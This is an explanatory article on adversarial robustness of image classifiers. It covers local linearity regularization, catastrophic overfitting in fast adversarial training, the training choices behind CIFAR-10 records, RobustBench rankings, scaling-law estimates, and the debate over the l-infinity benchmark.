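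Adversarial training looked slightly better than LLR until the attack became stronger. On the smaller WRN-28-8, switching from a weaker attack to the strongest lowered accuracy by 2.18 points for LLR and 5.64 for adversarial training. The team took this as a sign that ordinary adversarial training may leave some obfuscation. But TRADES lost only about one point on that network, so a method can have a small drop without an explicit linearity penalty.

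Part of the improvement came from the activation function, the non-linear function that a network applies after each layer. The gradient of the usual choice, ReLU, jumps at zero, but LLR's theory requires a smooth loss. The team therefore used softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU. Softplus alone raised adversarial training's score on the WRN-40-8 from 46.89% to 49.79%, about half of the gap to LLR, and left TRADES almost unchanged. All the methods in the table use softplus, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

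The two LLR networks trained with 10 and 15 search steps, more than the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues had used, so these results don't show that LLR saves computation. A separate experiment tested training with fewer steps on the WRN-28-8, with γ as the only penalty. With two search steps, LLR reached 44.50% accuracy under MultiTargeted, against 0% for two-step adversarial training. With one step, LLR reached only 1.6%.

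### Speed and accuracy on ImageNet

The evidence that LLR takes less compute to train comes from ImageNet, where the team trained a ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer image network, at 4/255. LLR used two search steps and took 7 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, while adversarial training used 30 steps and took 36 hours. LLR also had higher clean accuracy (72.7% against 69.2%) and robust accuracy (47.0% against 39.7%).

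LLR uses a fifteenth as many search steps as adversarial training but is only about five times faster, because the search is only part of its training time. Adversarial training needs 30 passes for the search and one for the weight update, so each pass takes about 1.2 of the 36 hours. At that rate, LLR's 7 hours equal about six passes, two of which are the search. The rest of the time goes to computing the gradient at the unaltered image and to the weight update, which is slow because the penalties contain a gradient that the update has to differentiate through, a procedure called double backpropagation.

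The accuracy figures come from the first 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 7.3 points. The choice of attack is a bigger concern. The team did not run the MultiTargeted attack on ImageNet because looping over 1,000 classes could take several days even on 50 GPUs. Its single-loss attack was still thorough, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts, but on CIFAR-10 an attack of this kind had overstated LLR's robustness by about two points and adversarial training's by more than five.

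The 30-step baseline may also have been slower than necessary. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-152 with a single attack step and ordinary ReLU, which kept 39.4% accuracy against 200 steps of PGD. With a smooth activation called SiLU, the same network reached 46.0%. They report that single-step training takes about one and a half times as long as ordinary training. The attacks and test images differ from those of Qin and colleagues, but the results suggest that much faster training could have matched the 30-step baseline and come close to LLR.

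LLR failed at 16/255, then a common perturbation budget for ImageNet. It needed ten search steps and reached 6.1% robust accuracy, compared with 6.3% for an adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1%. Qin and colleagues questioned the budget. In one attacked photograph of a bobsled, the perturbation had erased the kerb beside the track and added faint objects to the white background. Changes this visible don't fit the premise that the image's meaning stays the same. But that objection applies equally to every method, so it doesn't explain why LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than the adversarially trained network's.

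### How the figures held up

RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 model at 52.84% under AutoAttack, 0.03 points above the paper's figure. In April 2026 it ranked 69th, two places below the published TRADES model, which scored 53.08% against a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 7.9/255. The two models are in the opposite order in the paper, but the gap between them is too small to matter in either ranking.

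The ImageNet record lasted about a year. In 2020, Xie and colleagues reached 58.6% robust and 82.2% clean accuracy with EfficientNet-L1, a much larger network, and credited the improvement mainly to the architecture and the activation function. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracies of up to 64% for robust ImageNet models at the same budget. Larger networks explain only part of the progress. A ConvNeXt network with 28.6 million parameters, about half as many as a ResNet-152, reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack in tests on 1,000 images for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

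### Why cheap adversarial training collapses

The 0% results with one and two steps are examples of what researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. A network in single-step adversarial training gains robustness for a while, then loses nearly all of it within one pass through the data, although it still resists the attack used in training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Around the 23rd pass, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

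The loss stopped being locally linear at the same moment. They measured linearity as the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays constant across the perturbation budget, so after the drop the network was training on harmless images. In a network with four filters, they traced the damage to one filter that had become an edge detector and amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

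Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the two gradients. Unlike LLR, it doesn't search for a worst point, but it needs double backpropagation, which makes FGSM training about three times slower. At 8/255 it raised robust accuracy from 0.02% to 47.58%, compared with 50.04% for ten-step PGD.

The same paper challenges LLR's advantage in training with few steps. Two-step PGD with a different step size and learning-rate schedule did not collapse at 8/255 and reached 48.43% on a ResNet-18, compared with 44.50% for two-step LLR on a larger network. The attacks differed, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimated that this accounts for only about one point. The earlier 0% therefore reflects the training settings as well as the number of steps. At 16/255, their two-step training became unstable and averaged 9.92%. On ImageNet at 4/255, even single-step FGSM training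 of a ResNet-50 never collapsed, so LLR's gain there may owe less to preventing obfuscation than its motivation suggests. The gradient-size penalty accounts for 5.7 of the 7.3 points by which LLR beat adversarial training.

Later researchers kept the linearity penalty and tried to reduce the computation it required. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, added an error term like LLR's to single-step training. Their best version kept 50.9% accuracy against PGD and 45.8% against AutoAttack, close to the 46.4% of their TRADES baseline. Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*, avoided double backpropagation. Their method, ELLE, picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them. If the loss is linear, its value at the third point is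 the weighted average of its values at the other two, so ELLE penalises the squared difference from that average. According to *SORA* (2026), this takes three forward passes.

Neither ELLE nor GradAlign leads the field today. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network, training schedule and data. LIET, one of the strongest fast methods, works by removing label information during training.

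| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, mean ± standard deviation of three runs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 49 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 43 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 117 minutes |

Pan and Yao read ELLE's wide spread as a sign that it remains prone to the collapse. They did not test LLR itself.

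Researchers still regard the loss of linearity as part of the collapse but no longer agree that it is the root cause. Experiments on a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggested that high linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that FGSM explores and compares it to a backdoor, in which a network learns to react to a particular trigger pattern.

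*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) looks for the cause in the network's weights. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with their running average. Between two checkpoints, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then moved step by step from the averaged weights to those saved after the drop. Robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along the way, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, so training does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

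On this account, the drift ends in a jagged loss. But the directions of the training attack and of PGD began to diverge 200–300 batches before robustness fell, so the timing alone doesn't rule out lost linearity as a cause. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Combined with a new training loss that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with no collapse in four runs. Without the resets, two of four runs collapsed. Four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also did not rescue plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

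## Combining model size, data and training choices

Pan's remedy relies on a running average of the network's weights. Kohli's group had tested such an average, along with many other possible improvements to adversarial training, in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020). They trained more than 150 robust networks to learn which choices matter and what they achieve together. This was unclear from published results because papers differed in basic training settings as well as in their proposed methods.

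### One change at a time

The team started with a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They changed one factor at a time, usually training both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled images, which Carmon and colleagues had selected from the since-withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. Over ten runs, the unchanged network averaged 50.80% robust accuracy without the extra images and 58.41% with them, and results varied by about a quarter of a percentage point.

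For each of the other settings, the team trained two networks and reported the one that did better on held-out validation images. They also measured robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images throughout training and kept the weights that scored highest, a form of early stopping. Adversarial training needs this because of robust overfitting, in which further training makes a network worse at resisting attacks on new images. Doubling the training time lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points without the extra images and 1.43 points with them. The final test combined two gradient attacks from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted.

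| Change to the starting point | Gain with CIFAR-10 only (points) | Gain with extra images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Weight averaging | 1.41 | 0.73 |
| SiLU activation | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| 3:7 mix of labelled and unlabelled images | – | 0.95 |
| Newly selected set of 500,000 images | – | 0.71 |

Weight averaging costs almost nothing. After each training step, the algorithm updates a second copy of the weights, θ′, from the current weights θ:

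θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ

Training continues with the weights θ, but the finished classifier uses their average, θ′. With τ = 0.995, each new set of weights contributes 0.5% to the average, and its influence halves about every 138 steps. The averaged network stayed near its peak accuracy for about 25 passes through the data, so early stopping was less likely to miss the peak. Averaging over too many steps reduces accuracy. With the extra images, τ = 0.999 gave 57.16%, which is worse than no averaging. Chen and colleagues discovered the benefit of averaging at the same time and attributed it to a flatter loss.

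SiLU multiplies each value x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), replacing ReLU's corner at zero with a smooth curve. The paper's main text reports a gain of 0.80 points without extra images, but the accuracies in its appendix (51.40% and 50.80%) differ by only 0.60. Smoothness alone doesn't explain the gain. Softplus, the smooth function that had helped in the LLR experiments, scored slightly below ReLU in both settings, and ELU, another smooth function, scored lower still.

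Depth improved robustness more than width did for the same training time. A WRN-46-15 and the shallower, wider WRN-28-20 both took about five hours to train, but the WRN-46-15 was more robust by 0.96 points without extra images and 0.66 points with them.

The team varied both the number of unlabelled images and their share of each training batch. With a new selection from the same collection, they reached 57.29% using 200,000 images, 59.12% using 500,000 and 58.89% using a million. They concluded that the last half million were too unlike CIFAR-10 to help. But the drop of 0.23 points is no larger than the variation between runs, and unlabelled images made up only half of every batch in these tests. When the team raised that share to 70%, the million-image set gained 1.32 points, reaching about 60.2%. The larger set may simply have needed a larger share of the training time.

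Some common techniques did not help. RandAugment, which applies random distortions to training images, lowered robust accuracy by 3.4 points without extra images and 5.9 points with them. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly less certain answers, had no consistent effect. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did help, since removing it lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points.

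The study also revised an earlier result from the group, in which Qin and colleagues had recorded 0% robust accuracy after training with one or two attack steps. Using larger step sizes and early stopping, Gowal and colleagues reached 33.48% with one step and 47.75% with two. Increasing the number of steps from ten to sixteen improved the baseline by 0.51 points.

### Gains that disappear under stronger attacks

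MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) treats images the network misclassifies differently from those it gets right. A WRN-70-16 trained with MART and the extra images had 71.08% accuracy against 20-step PGD, which would have beaten the record at the time by more than 11 points. Its accuracy fell to 60.63% under the team's stronger attacks.

The choice of loss for the training attack can have a similar effect. Gowal and colleagues used the margin loss to find training perturbations, then tested the network with 40-step PGD on the same loss. With the extra images, the network scored 61.53%, slightly above the 61.46% for the usual cross-entropy loss. Under the stronger attacks, the scores fell to 55.18% for the margin loss and 58.41% for cross-entropy. Training with the margin loss had partly made the 40-step attack less effective without making the network as robust to stronger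 attacks, so a researcher who used that attack to select methods would have chosen the worse one.

### The records and where they came from

For the final models, the team combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, more than seven times as many as the starting network. When they trained with extra images, they also used the 3:7 mix. They applied the same settings to the ℓ2 norm and to CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

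| Test | Extra images | Earlier record | 2020 model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | no | 53.74% | 57.20% | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | yes | 59.53% | 65.88% | 6.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | no | 69.24% | 74.50% | 5.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | yes | 72.91% | 80.53% | 7.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | no | 18.95% | 30.03% | 11.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | yes | 28.42% | 36.88% | 8.46 |

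The ℓ2 and CIFAR-100 gains overstate the effect of the training choices, because the earlier records belonged to much smaller networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-18).

The 6.35-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes partly from the larger network. The earlier record, set by Carmon and colleagues, used a WRN-28-10. With the new training choices, a network of that size reached 62.80%, 3.27 points above the record. Moving to the WRN-70-16 added the other 3.08 points. Better images also contributed to the gain, since the large network reached 65.06% with the older image set, about 0.8 points less than with the new one.

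The separate experiments show what each change does to the starting network, but not how much it contributes to the final one, because the team did not remove the changes one by one. The effects seem to overlap little at the smaller size, because the gains from TRADES, averaging, SiLU, the mix and the new images add up to 4.56 points, and the combined WRN-28-10 gained 4.35. The effects of other choices depended on context. A cosine learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps gradually, lowered the result by 0.54 points on the starting network with extra images but raised it by 0.24 on the large network with averaged weights. Differences as small as 0.24 mean little here, since each variant's result is the better of two runs while the baseline's is an average of ten.

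### Generated images replace scraped ones

The record lasted about five months. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the 65.88% model ranks 13th, and no known attack has reduced its robust accuracy below the team's own figure of 65.87%.

Most of the models above it were trained on images from a generative model. Such a model learns from CIFAR-10 and can produce as many new images as needed, so researchers no longer need to scrape the web. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 66.11% with 100 million generated images, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. Both used a WRN-70-16, so the improvement over 2020 did not come from a larger network. A WRN-28-10 from the 2023 paper reached 67.31%, beating the 2020 record with less than a seventh of the parameters.

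*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds first place with 73.71%. The researchers trained a WRN-94-16 on 300 million generated images and used TRADES, SiLU and weight averaging with τ = 0.995, as in the 2020 study.

The second-place entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score than the first. It adds an operation to a finished network that suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their average. With this operation added, Bartoldson and colleagues' model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. But the operation has no useful gradient, and an attack that substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced the score to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the unmodified model's AutoAttack score. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%,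 but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%.

The leaderboard copy omits some later records, including one from 2025. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. Researchers had thought that vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, were unsuitable for small datasets. In a test of different mixtures of real and generated training images, a smaller transformer reached 56.85% accuracy against 40-step PGD when trained only on real CIFAR-10 images and 73.56% when trained only on generated ones.

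The architecture accounts for a modest part of the record gain in accuracy. After 2,000 passes, the smaller transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 WRN-70-16. The rest of the gain came from using a larger transformer and training for 10,000 passes.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a still higher robust accuracy, 76.4%, after replacing the final layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The new layer compares an image's features with typical features for each class, which it calculates partly from the other images in the same batch. Clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the design obfuscates gradients and built a special attack to compensate. The original network scores 74.1% under Wang's tests and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so Wang's robust accuracies aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.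 An adapted attack lowered MeanSparse's score by 2.2 points, about as much as the 2.3-point gain Wang reports.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated what more computation could achieve. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on generated images of varying quality and fitted the results to a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. Better images lower E and change B, the size of the part that more data can remove.

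Better generated images also make it worthwhile to use more of any added computation on data. With the poorest generator, the best use of ten times as much computation was a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With one of the best generators, it was a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images.

Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The top entry used a little over 10²¹, so this estimate extends the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes Wide ResNets and the same training method. The estimate is good evidence that enlarging the current method is impractical, but it is of little use for predicting what a new method could do.

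Human accuracy levels off at about the same point. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed participants images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the top model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original labels. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in an image labeled "horse". If this estimate is right, the top model is about 16 points short of human performance, not 26. The estimate also conflicts with the assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label intact, at least when the attack targets a robust network.

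### What the ranking leaves out

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy and shows clean accuracy beside it, but it doesn't show how an ordinary network of the same design would perform. In *VanillaBench*, Niklas Bunzel added that comparison. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower for robust models than for matched ordinary networks. The average gap was 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

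More than half of the CIFAR-10 matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel found no published figure for an ordinary WRN-70-16 and used a WRN-40-8 with 95.34% accuracy instead. The average gap for the 41 exact matches was 7.92 points, so the approximations don't seem to cause the result. However, the average includes many older and weaker models. Compared with the same WRN-40-8, the 2020 model is 4.2 points less accurate when trained with extra images and about 10 points less accurate without them. The ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, and Wu and colleagues' transformer slightly exceeds the WRN-40-8 figure.

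The ranking also covers only one kind of change. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, attacked ten leaderboard models, including the one that scored 65.88%, under ℓ∞ and other norms. Their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under ℓ∞. The models were consistently weakest under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all changes and so allows large changes to a few pixels. Talluri's table attributes some scores to the wrong networks, and the size of the drop depends on the budgets chosen for each norm, so the finding that accuracy drops is more reliable than the 23.5-point figure.

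Robustness to small perturbations carries over to only some natural variations. According to *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks with changes in structure but not colour.

### Whether to keep the benchmark

These gaps leave open whether small ℓ∞ changes are still worth studying. Carlini and colleagues defend them as a minimum test, which they can be even if they don't resemble real attacks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a broader reason, calling adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend. Getting a model to agree with people about small pictures should be easier than getting it to agree with them about every possible text and image, yet researchers have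 not managed the first in a decade of work.

As evidence, they repeatedly started from random noise and altered it until a network assigned more than 90% probability to a particular class, such as cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure.

A set with so many dimensions nearly fills the space of possible images, so any photograph is close to some image that the network confidently classifies as a cat. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set grows from few dimensions to all the dimensions of the space. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust remained far from the human figure.

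The correlation doesn't prove that lower dimension causes robustness. The 90% threshold may also affect the comparison, since robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about test images they classify correctly, so the images in their sets are ones about which they are unusually confident. Researchers still have reason to study the models on the leaderboard beyond their rank, because generated images began to look right to people only for the few classes with the lowest dimensions.

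Bartoldson and colleagues would keep the problem but restrict the attack to images that still fit their original label. This would remove the errors that people share with the networks, but someone would have to decide which altered images remain valid. The fixed ℓ∞ budget requires no such judgement, so it is easy to apply identically to every model.
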